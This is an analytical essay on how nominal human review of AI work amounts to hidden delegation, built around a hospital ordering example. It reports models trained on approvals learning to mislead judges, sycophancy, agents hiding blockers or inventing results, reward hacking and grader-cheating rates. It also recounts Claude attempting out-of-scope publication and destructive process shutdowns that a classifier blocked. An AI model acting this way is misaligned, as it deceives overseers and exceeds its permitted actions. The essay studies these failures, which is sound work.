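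*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition, treats people, AI agents and their surroundings as a single system. On this view, the hospital's workflow may pursue full shelves even if the software doesn't. The rule drafts orders from stock counts, the clerk approves them for delivery, and a manager raises the target when the wards complain.

These cases suggest the argument is strongest when five conditions hold at once. The table assumes staff complete the one-off plan without stopping to question it.

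| Condition | Calculator | Translation | One-off plan | Hospital orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic effect | In practice | Yes | In practice | Yes |
| Wide discretion | No | Over wording only | Yes | Over quantities, timing and suppliers |
| Standing aim | No | No | Until the plan ends | Yes |
| Loop through results | No | No | Only if the plan creates one | Yes |

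The effect has to be automatic because anyone who handles the work after approval can act as a second reviewer. A supplier who phones to ask whether the hospital wants 4,000 boxes may catch what the clerk missed. The other conditions also come in degrees. A spending cap reduces the system's discretion, and a contract that ends in six months gives people an occasion to reconsider the aim.

AI research comes closer to meeting all five conditions than purchasing does. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results. This work leaves the agents wide discretion and has no natural end, and the results of one experiment shape the next.

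People at these companies still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. For other decisions, whether people have delegated the goal depends largely on how good their approvals are. Pistillo and colleagues warn that once agents set research priorities, staff may lose track of both which goals the agents are pursuing and how.

### Delegation that nobody decided on

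In ordinary speech, people delegate on purpose. Just as a night watchman who falls asleep hasn't delegated the building to a burglar, a clerk who stops reading what he approves hasn't delegated purchasing to the software. This seems to count against inferring that the software holds an aim "by delegation" because it determines what happens.

Some researchers define delegation without mentioning intention. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) describes it as an observable transfer of control over carrying out a task and making decisions. The paper distinguishes delegation from trust, which is how the user perceives the system, and from trustworthiness, which depends on what the system is actually like. Observers identify what users have delegated by looking at which parts of a task they hand over, how they check the output, and when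 they take back control. By that standard, a hospital whose clerk never checks the orders or intervenes has delegated its ordering, even if the clerk's job description requires both.

Pistillo and colleagues also allow for "unintentional Handoff", their term for the time between an AI agent's action and an effective human response. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. When the clerk approves a faulty order, months may pass before anything like that flag prompts someone to look again.

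The watchman example does show that "hold that aim" is ambiguous. Controlling a hospital's purchases doesn't depend on caring about the result, since a purchasing officer who is indifferent to the hospital has that control and a patient who cares a great deal about full shelves does not. If holding an aim means controlling the choices that serve it, the hospital's system holds the aim of full shelves. But the phrase could also mean choosing outputs because they lead to full shelves, and the clerk's inattention is no evidence that the system does that.

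### Losing the reviewer does not create a motive

The main objection to the argument builds on this difference. Many of the worst dangers of giving an AI system a goal in the world arise because the system then chooses its outputs for their effects, which gives it reason to hoard resources, mislead people and avoid shutdown. The clerk's reading doesn't affect how the system chooses, so if it was drafting orders without regard to their effects, it will continue to do so after the clerk stops reading them. More of its mistakes will reach the hospital, but the kinds of mistakes it makes won't change.

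Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has described an oracle for which this would be true even if it had far more knowledge than any person. It would search its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and output its best guess, without modelling the answer's effects. To deceive or manipulate people, a system has to predict how they will respond to its answers. An oracle that never makes that prediction can't plan to deceive anyone, however carelessly they review its answers. Even if a machine carried out every answer immediately, the oracle would have no reason to change its answers to suit the machine.

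In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), Byrnes described one way to build such a system. Developers hide parts of a fixed collection of data, and the system learns to predict them. After a poor prediction, training adjusts the system so that it would have done better on that item. Because training only corrects past predictions, it doesn't reward the system for making future data easier to predict. The developers then freeze the system and use it only to answer questions, worded so that the answers don't involve the system's own influence. For example, they might ask how someone would probably design a better solar cell in a world without artificial general intelligence.

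Bengio and colleagues give another reason to think that such a system's errors would be less dangerous than a schemer's. A harm that takes many steps requires many wrong answers that all support it, and a system whose training never pushes it towards the harm would produce that pattern only by accident. In the hospital, unrelated mistakes might leave too many gloves one week and too few the next, but building a secret reserve would take hundreds of errors in the same direction. This argument has limits, because a single wrong target of 4,000 would also push every order in the same direction, without any scheming.

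The objection refutes any claim that nominal review gives a system a motive, but it doesn't show that the system lacked one to begin with. Byrnes labelled the 2019 proposal as brainstorming, later became less confident in the explanation of why the system wouldn't seek out predictable data, and eventually lost enthusiasm for the approach. *underspecification of oracle ai* describes an obstacle to what it calls "consequence-blindness", which means producing outputs without regard to their effects. Training on historical data can produce any of several policies that fit the data equally well but behave differently in new situations. A good record on old orders therefore can't establish that the hospital's system is blind to consequences.

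The hospital also fails to meet most of Byrnes's conditions. Its questions to the system are about the real hospital, where the system's orders affect the answers. The system sees the results of those orders every morning, and its supplier may retrain it on those results, which could give it the missing motive.

### How acting on an answer can supply agency

Even a system with no motive can determine events once people rely on it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that when somebody acts on an oracle's output, the output helps to cause what it describes, and several different predictions may each come true if announced. Suppose the system forecasts that the wards will use 400 boxes of gloves this week. The hospital buys 400, the nurses see half-empty shelves and avoid waste, and they use 400. If the forecast had been 600, the shelves would have been full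 and the nurses might have used 600. Either forecast would have been correct, and whichever one the system gave would have determined how many gloves the hospital used.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts that an oracle whose users act on its answers may count as an agent that affects the world indirectly. It argues that this becomes worrying if the oracle has goals in the world. For example, an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions could do better by making the world more predictable. A forecast of the number of gloves influences that number because people rely on the forecast, but a tendency to push the number in a particular direction must come from something else.

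*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that the answer itself can be the further source. In the essay's story, a language model has no wants, no memory between answers, and no ability to plan beyond what a human could in about ten seconds of thought. Its user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and run all the code.

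The program is a simple agent, because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. The model wrote it because it had learned to give effective answers and this was one, not because it wanted to become an agent. In the main story, the user reads the program, works out what it does and decides not to run it. In an alternative version, the user runs it, and copies of the program keep improving one another until they are out of control.

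A thought experiment can't show how likely such a runaway would be, but the two endings differ only in a person's decision about an output. According to the essay, a model with no motive would be safer in one respect, because it wouldn't try to persuade the user to run the program. This helps only if the user might refuse, and a reviewer who approves everything will run the program without being persuaded.

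Something similar could happen in the hospital even if the system isn't unusually intelligent. Suppose it drafts a standing order for the supplier's software to send more gloves whenever stock falls below 200 boxes. The draft is sensible, and the system's objective ends once it has written it. But when the clerk approves the order, another program starts pursuing a standing aim on the hospital's behalf. Limiting the system's objective to producing a deliverable therefore doesn't prevent the deliverable from setting up something with an objective of its own.

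In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith focuses on systems that use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. He says that a system that can only answer questions may qualify, because it may choose its answers to promote an objective. The hospital therefore can't conclude that its system has no goals just because it only produces drafts.

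On the other hand, Carlsmith doesn't count a system as an agent if it only generates plans and doesn't do so to promote its own objectives. By that standard, the model in the paperclip story isn't an agent when it writes the program, and it doesn't become one when the user runs it. The agent is the program, or the program and the model together. So the clerk's approval can create a new agent without giving any goals to the system that wrote the draft.

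### Control handed over and goals acquired

Nominal review gives the system control of the choices that serve an aim. Whether the system also has the aim depends on how it chooses its outputs, and a system that has the aim raises different worries from one that only controls the choices. Carlsmith contrasts ordinary accidents with the harm that a power-seeking system could do. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up. The unwanted gloves are also an ordinary accident. They will arrive every day until somebody corrects the target, but nothing will try to prevent the correction.

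The two kinds of risk can combine. A system with the goal of building a reserve of gloves could probably get a 5% increase past even a careful clerk, but a 50% increase would likely attract attention. With a clerk who approves everything, it could add 50% until somebody in the storeroom complained. The lack of real review allows the system to hoard much more, though it didn't create the goal. It also makes the hoarding harder to detect from the system's behaviour, since the system no longer needs to mislead the clerk.

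So the argument's final step holds for some safety properties but not others. The table compares effective and nominal review with *declared delegation*, in which the people in charge acknowledge that they have given the system a goal and add safeguards designed for that. An example is a hospital that tells its system to keep the shelves full, caps its daily spending and sets an alarm for unusual orders.

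Even under nominal review, the form of the deliverable limits the system's scope. An order form for medical supplies can be used to order little else, even if nobody reads it. Code can do almost anything the machine running it can do, so this protection is much weaker for unread code. Nominal review also preserves a point at which someone could step in. The clerk could start reading the forms again, which would be easier than adding a clerk to a system that never had one, but this helps only if something prompts the clerk to do so.

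| Safety property | Effective review | Nominal review | Declared delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception of errors | The reviewer stops most faults of the kinds they can judge | The reviewer stops few faults, though people further along may notice some | Automatic limits, alarms and audits stop the faults they were designed for |
| Limits on scope | Both the form of the deliverable and the reviewer impose limits | Only the form of the deliverable imposes limits, which are tight for a supply order and loose for code | The system's permissions and budget impose limits |
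| Chance to stop | Before each deliverable takes effect | At the same point, but probably not until visible harm makes someone look | At any time, if people have built a way to stop the system and watch for reasons to use it |
| Incentive to influence events | Depends on how the system chooses its outputs | The same as under effective review, but with more opportunity to act on it | Likely, because people have asked for a result in the world |
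| Knowledge of what was delegated | People know that they have kept the decision | People may believe they have kept a decision that the system now makes | People know which decisions they have handed over |

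## What approval teaches the system

The company that makes the hospital's ordering system could record which drafts the clerk approves and use that record to improve the software. A careless click would then let a faulty order through and also count as evidence that the order was good, so later versions would draft more orders like it.

Approvals can shape a system in several ways. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people judge a sample of outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Training then adjusts the language model to produce outputs with higher predicted scores. A company can also train the system to imitate drafts that clerks approved. Or it can use approvals without training on them, by testing two versions with its customers and releasing the one whose drafts clerks reject less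 often.

### A good order and an approved order

"Produce a good order" is an output-directed objective, because anyone can judge the order by comparing it with the stock count. "Get this order approved" is a small world-directed objective, because it depends on what the clerk does after the draft is finished. Both objectives favour the same drafts if the clerk reliably approves sound orders and rejects faulty ones, but they start to favour different drafts as the clerk's judgement weakens.

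Suppose a ward's stock count is sometimes missing, and the system has two ways of dealing with it. The first method estimates the quantity and adds a note to tell the clerk. It puts a note on 30% of its orders, and 5% of its orders are faulty. The second method copies last month's quantity and adds a confident justification instead of a note. Its orders look tidier, but 15% are faulty.

An attentive clerk rejects 80% of faulty orders and 2% of sound ones, whichever method produced them. An inattentive clerk ignores the quantities but dislikes notes, rejecting 10% of orders with a note and 1% of orders without one.

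| | Method that flags gaps | Method that hides gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty orders | 5% | 15% |
| Approval rate, attentive clerk | 94.1% | 86.3% |
| Approval rate, inattentive clerk | 96.3% | 99.0% |
| Approval rate, clerk who approves everything | 100% | 100% |

The attentive clerk's approvals favour the sounder method, and the inattentive clerk's favour the one that only looks sounder. To see what training might do with this difference, suppose the system starts by using each method for half its orders, and each round of training multiplies the odds of using a method by its approval rate. With the inattentive clerk, the odds in favour of hiding gaps after n rounds are

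(0.990 / 0.963)^n

After 100 rounds, the odds that the system hides gaps are about 16 to 1, or about 94% of cases. The share of faulty orders has risen from 10% to 14.4%, but the approval rate has also risen, from 97.7% to 98.8%. A manager who tracked approvals would conclude that the training had worked. With the attentive clerk, the system would favour the sounder method just as strongly after about 32 rounds.

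Real training is much messier than this, but the example shows that in reinforcement learning, a clerk who rejects some orders for reasons that have little to do with whether they are sound does more harm than one who approves everything. The clerk who approves everything gives both methods the same score, so reinforcement learning doesn't push the system toward either. But if the company trains the system to copy approved drafts, that clerk puts every faulty order into the examples.

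All of this can happen without the system wanting approval. It might learn a habit of leaving out notes and keep doing so even if nobody reviewed its work. Or it might learn to predict what the clerk will overlook and start sending its oddest orders late in the afternoon. Training on approvals would then have given the system a motive that concerns the world.

### A loop between weak review and training

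Mitchell and colleagues argue that weak review and training could make each other worse. A tired overseer approves a plan because its explanation reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These give the next overseer less reason to stop and think, so approvals become an even less reliable guide to quality. Over time, the overseer's own skills may also decline from lack of use.

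AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. It can happen without any developer intending it, whenever the measure, such as user approval, differs from the goal, which here is correct work that somebody has examined properly. When the measure is approval, Mitchell and colleagues write, the human rater can become "the exploitable part of the reward channel".

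Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and report no experiment in which one ran. To test for it, researchers would have to train several versions of a system on its own reviewers' approvals and give the reviewers work with planted faults after each version. Mitchell and colleagues propose a simpler check, which is to see whether a system's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue.

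Other information can also slow or stop the loop. If the company counts returned goods and complaints from the wards as well as approvals, the method that hides gaps will lose some of its advantage, at least for faults that people on the wards notice.

### Models that became more convincing but not more correct

There is direct evidence that training on imperfect judgements makes faults harder for people to see, which is one part of the loop. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after ordinary RLHF. The models were small even for the time, with about seven billion parameters, so the results are best read as an early demonstration.

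In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers already knew which answers were right, and a program counted as correct if it passed its tests, about 34 on average. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more when they were right, didn't know which version of the model had produced the work, and never saw the same question twice.

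The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people who judged similar arguments with no time limit, and the other from the public's preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, a program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this standard after observing that people checking programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests each. The reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) nearly as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and more closely than true correctness did (0.49).

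Approval rose much more than correctness, which barely changed. The table converts the published rates into catch rates.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Catch rate before and after training | Wrong verdicts before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements with no time limit | 6.0 | 59.0% → 34.9% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 53.3% → 29.8% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
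| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 70.4% → 52.1% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, people ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss. They put in no less time after the model's training than before, using their full three minutes on the questions both times and spending slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds against 540). The problem was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of the judges making more errors after the model's training. The catch rates come only from problems that both versions of a model got wrong, so they didn't fall simply because the problems the model still got wrong after training were harder.

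Training changed the outputs. Before training, a model's argument for a wrong answer might begin by supporting one option and end by supporting the other, which people noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented or took out of context was more persuasive. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed in full. In one example, a program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the judge's first test.

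Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models did become more correct and misled people far less. This suggests that the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The problem arose even though the first reward model had learned from people who took as long as they liked. A reward model copies its judges imperfectly, so training can exploit the errors in the copy as well as the judges' own. A reward model trained on three-second approvals would probably have more errors to exploit.

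The problem may be hard to detect from a model's internal activity. The researchers tried a *probe*, a detector that reads this activity, but it did little better than guessing on the models from this experiment. A similar probe had almost perfectly spotted bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it on cue.

### Flattery and missing obstacles

OpenAI later had a similar problem in a product with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days. The updated model had become *sycophantic*: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but users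 in a trial seemed to like the update.

Research on sycophancy supports this. Mitchell and colleagues cite one study in which sycophantic models endorsed users' actions more often than human judges did, yet users preferred them to less sycophantic models and trusted them more. In another study, of real conversations with Claude, people gave good ratings to exchanges that had left their beliefs, values or actions less in touch with reality. Flattery matters less to a clerk reading an order for saline, but these studies show that approval can reward behaviour that weakens judgement.

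A system that leaves out bad news is a more immediate problem for someone reviewing finished work. Mitchell and colleagues describe research on *agentic upward deception*, in which AI agents that couldn't do a task as asked hid the failure from the person in charge. Some reported unsupported results, replaced a source they couldn't reach with another, or made up a file.

Recent commercial models show a milder form of this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety document, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's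 coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

In the hospital, the system might fail to open one ward's stock file, use last month's number and report that all the orders were ready. Leaving the failure out of the report removes the clerk's best reason to look closer. A problem the clerk would have seen becomes a silent defect, like those that most participants in the "Looks Fine to Me" experiment failed to fix.

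These results don't establish that approval caused the omissions. Training might have favoured short reports for other reasons, or the models might be poor at judging which obstacles matter. They are less likely to have been unaware of the obstacles, since the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises the system card as describing "known obstacles". The effect of the extra instructions is encouraging because it means the models can report obstacles when told to, but a hospital that used the same model without those instructions wouldn't benefit. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests may be a less reliable guide to its everyday reports.

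The same model does very well on a different measure of honesty. The safety company Gray Swan used 25 scenarios to test how often agents fooled a scoring system instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. So training doesn't inevitably produce a model that cheats, and developers' choices seem to make an enormous difference. But a low rate of cheating doesn't guarantee full reports. An agent can work honestly, run into a missing file, and still hand over a summary that doesn't mention it.

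### Rewarding judgement instead of results

Some researchers have proposed, as a safety measure, basing an AI system's behaviour entirely on a person's approval. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an *approval-directed agent*. Before acting, the agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating.

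An approval-directed agent has no standing goal of its own to protect. A system whose goal is to keep shelves full has a reason to resist being switched off, since the shelves might then run low. An approval-directed agent would resist only if it expected the overseer, on reflection, to rate resistance above compliance. If the overseer later realises that the hospital has been ordering too many gloves, the agent expects different ratings and changes its behaviour. Any planning it does for the future comes from the overseer's view of which actions are wise.

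The phrase "after considering it at length" matters because it makes Christiano's agent aim at a judgement the overseer would make, rather than the click the overseer is about to make. The agent could therefore behave well while the overseer was asleep, provided it predicted that judgement accurately. But it has to learn to do so from examples. Fifty orders that a clerk had studied for half an hour each would be useful, while a hundred thousand quick approvals would mostly teach it what the clerk approves when busy.

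Farquhar and colleagues developed a related idea into a training method in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ and r₃ are later ones, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that discounts the future. Because later rewards count, a system can learn a plan whose early steps are useful only because they make a later trick possible. MONA trains each step on two quantities that don't depend on what happens afterwards:

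rᴵ + rᴬ

The immediate reward is rᴵ, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The system can still learn to take actions that help only later, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

Suppose the clerk's screen highlights any order more than twice the usual quantity, and the system can edit the product record that holds that quantity. On Monday it raises the usual number of gloves from 400 to 4,000. The edit brings no extra approvals that day, but afterwards the screen stops highlighting oversized glove orders and the clerk approves more of them. If this leads to three extra approvals over the following months, ordinary reinforcement learning credits Monday's edit with nearly three approvals, and the system learns to make such edits. Under MONA, the edit gets no credit for those later approvals. Its reward depends only on the clerk's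 judgment of it on Monday, and a clerk who understood the record would mark it down.

One experiment with MONA had a similar structure. A language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests. MONA avoided this by scoring the tests on an overseer's opinion of them instead of on whether the later program passed.

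MONA reduces reward hacking that takes several steps but leaves hacks that fit into a single step, which Farquhar and colleagues consider easier to deal with. An overseer who needs to judge just one step can see the whole of it. But if review is nominal and the clerk gives every step full marks, editing the product record scores the same as leaving it alone. MONA still gives the system no credit for the later approvals, so some of the protection remains, but nothing steers the system away from the edit, and it doesn't learn which steps would help the hospital in the long run. If the clerk instead gives higher marks to whatever looks diligent, the system learns to make each step look diligent.

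Both proposals rely on the overseer for foresight that would otherwise come from pursuing results. This is a good trade-off when the overseer has thought about the matter. If a hospital used either method with a clerk who had stopped reading the work, the system would have no goals of its own and no guidance from the clerk.

### Approvals that never reach training

One objection is that AI developers usually don't train on a clerk's approvals. Many business contracts forbid a software company to train on its customers' data. Much of the reinforcement learning behind current models uses automatic tests or other AI models as graders, and Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving from human feedback to AI feedback because it is cheaper. If the hospital's approvals stay in its own records, a tired clerk there can't make the next version of the system worse.

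The reply is right about many workplaces, so rubber-stamping AI work doesn't necessarily create the loop. But this doesn't affect the results of Wen and colleagues, because the judgements that shaped their models came from training, not from customers. Whoever or whatever grades outputs during training can also work too quickly or give high marks too easily. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists changes to its grading during reinforcement learning among the reasons GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than the model before it, which suggests that grading matters and that developers can improve it.

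Replacing the person with an AI grader changes which faults get through but doesn't ensure that fewer do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and it seems at odds with the model's low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests. But an AI grader that prefers tidy orders would teach the system to leave out its notes, just as the inattentive clerk would.

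A company that bans training on clerks' decisions can still use them to compare versions. If it tried the two drafting methods on 1,000 orders each, the inattentive clerk would approve about 963 from the method that flags gaps and about 990 from the one that hides them. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, so a company that judged by approvals would confidently release the worse version.

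A system may even adapt without a new version. Many AI agents keep records between sessions or can look up earlier work. If the hospital's system can read its past orders and finds that the clerk sent back 10% of orders with a note but only 1% of those without, it could start leaving out the notes by the following week.

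## What changes when the delegation is not acknowledged

Once a clerk approves the hospital's orders without reading them, the software decides what to buy. The hospital can acknowledge this and plan for it, which is declared delegation, or keep treating the clerk's approval as a check, which is hidden delegation. Hidden delegation may be more dangerous even when the software makes the same mistakes, because people behave differently when they believe someone is checking the orders.

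### Safeguards that seem unnecessary

A hospital that knew nobody was reading the orders would probably protect itself in other ways. It could limit what the software spends each day, let it buy only from suppliers who accept returns, and set an alarm for any order more than twice the usual size. If gloves cost $8 a box, the usual 400 boxes cost $3,200 and the mistaken 4,000 cost $32,000, so a daily limit of $10,000 would block the mistaken order even if nobody read it.

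With a clerk in place, the same protections can look like a waste of money. Suppose the software drafts 1,000 orders a month, 20 of them are faulty, and each faulty order that gets through costs $500. The manager thinks the clerk catches 80% of the faulty orders, so he or she expects four to get through and cost $2,000. An alarm that stops half of those would save $1,000 a month, so the manager won't pay $3,000 a month for it. If the clerk really catches 5%, 19 faulty orders get through and cost $9,500. The alarm would then save $4,750, well above its price, but the manager has no reason to do that calculation.

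This argument assumes that people treat the clerk as a substitute for other safeguards, but they don't have to. A hospital that had a spending limit before it bought the software would probably keep the limit. Acknowledging the delegation helps only if somebody then adds the other safeguards. A hospital that dismisses the clerk and changes nothing else is no safer, even though it has been honest that the software does the ordering.

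### Blame for the person who clicked

When the 4,000 boxes arrive, the log shows that a clerk approved the order, but not that the clerk had 1,200 orders to review that day or who decided that one person could review that many.

Madeleine Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In a complex automated system, the person nearest to an accident can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control over what happened. But while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary published by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

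Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the operators thought it had closed because of a control room light that showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who rarely flew by hand at that height suddenly had to work out what was wrong. People made real mistakes in both cases, but Elish objects that public accounts focused on those mistakes and paid much less attention to the design that had made them likely.

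When a system is reliable, people can stop paying attention to it. Before Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 crashed in 2021, its pilots failed to monitor their engine instruments for several minutes while the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was malfunctioning. The JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal, argues that the law can't make people intervene at the moment a system fails, because that is when they are least engaged.

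By the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility, the hospital's clerk doesn't deserve all of the blame, because a clerk with 18 seconds per order has the power to refuse but seldom knows enough to use it. The clerk might still deserve some blame for never telling anyone that the job had become impossible, but the manager who set the workload deserves more. Blaming the clerk is also impractical as well as unfair, because the hospital may hire a more careful replacement, give that person the same 1,200 orders, and get the same result.

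Porter, Ryan and colleagues note that keeping a person in the loop is one practical answer to the worry that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does, though the nearest operator may take the blame. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) proposes moving legal liability away from that person and towards people outside the loop. For the hospital, those would include its managers and the software's supplier, who might still dispute how much each should pay. AIhub, which publishes commentary on AI research, describes cases in which no single actor controls every step leading to harm. It also notes that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some claims in such cases easier to bring.

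Ben Green, a researcher on government technology, thinks that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies from around the world and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although most of the evidence suggested otherwise. Because officials believed in the oversight, they could also justify adopting inaccurate or unfair algorithms. If someone complained about a bad risk score, both the agency and the company that built the algorithm could say that the score was only advice and that a staff member made the decision.

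Green's argument is strongest for systems that are too flawed to use without a person correcting them. For example, a hospital would be wrong to buy unreliable ordering software on the grounds that "a clerk checks everything." The argument is weaker if the software is good enough to run alone, since the clerk then isn't what justifies it. Abolishing the oversight rules would not stop agencies from buying bad algorithms, so Green wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

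### How European law treats token review

The law sometimes gives an organisation a reason to keep a reviewer who approves everything without checking it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, it must normally let people ask for human intervention and contest the result. If an employee clicking "approve" were enough to stop a decision counting as "solely" automated, organisations could avoid these restrictions with very little effort.

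European data protection authorities tried to close that gap in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and make more than a token gesture. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that review becomes "compliance theatre" if reviewers lose the ability to judge the work, even though nobody set out to evade the law.

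Article 22 wouldn't apply to the hospital's glove orders, because they aren't decisions about a person. It could apply if the software also proposed which discharged patients should get oxygen equipment at home. Clerk A, who catches 80% of faults, would be a real reviewer of those proposals if A could see the patients' records and overrule the software. Clerk B, who rejects 3% at random, affects the results but doesn't consider the data, so under the guidelines the decisions should still count as solely automated.

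In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan, and SCHUFA would explain the person's score only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people could be left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

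If the oxygen software scored each patient and Clerk B followed the score, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the score could count as the decision, regardless of B's job description. Clerk A's position is less clear. A might read every file and still give the score most of the weight because it was usually right, and the court did not specify how much weight is too much.

The EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Glove ordering isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the oxygen software would probably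 qualify if a public hospital used it, since the list covers decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare services.

Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes proposed in November 2025, would delay it until December 2, 2027 at the latest for listed uses and August 2, 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. AIhub also describes meaningful enforcement as delayed to 2027–2028. On that timetable, the hospital would have about another year before the rule covered its oxygen software.

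Article 14 specifies no catch rate, so even then it might not expose Clerk B. The supplier could provide clear instructions and a stop button, and the hospital could train B and put B's authority in writing. A regulator could check all of that without learning whether B ever stops a bad decision. The word "effectively" lets a regulator ask for more, but somebody would have to test B's work to find out whether B stops bad decisions. The GDPR rule has the same problem.

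### Claude Code's automatic check

Anthropic openly replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an AI classifier in August 2026. From August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen another setting. In this mode, the classifier checks each action and blocks those that seem destructive, impossible to undo, or aimed outside the user's working environment.

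This is declared delegation in a fairly full sense, because Anthropic told users they would no longer approve each step and built safeguards for that situation. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secret data outside the organisation. A user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The classifier also sets aside any user-written rule that would let almost every command through.

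Anthropic reports that in its own offices, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, and the classifier stopped it. This attempt resembles the hospital's problem, because publishing the report would have completed the task. In another session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors.

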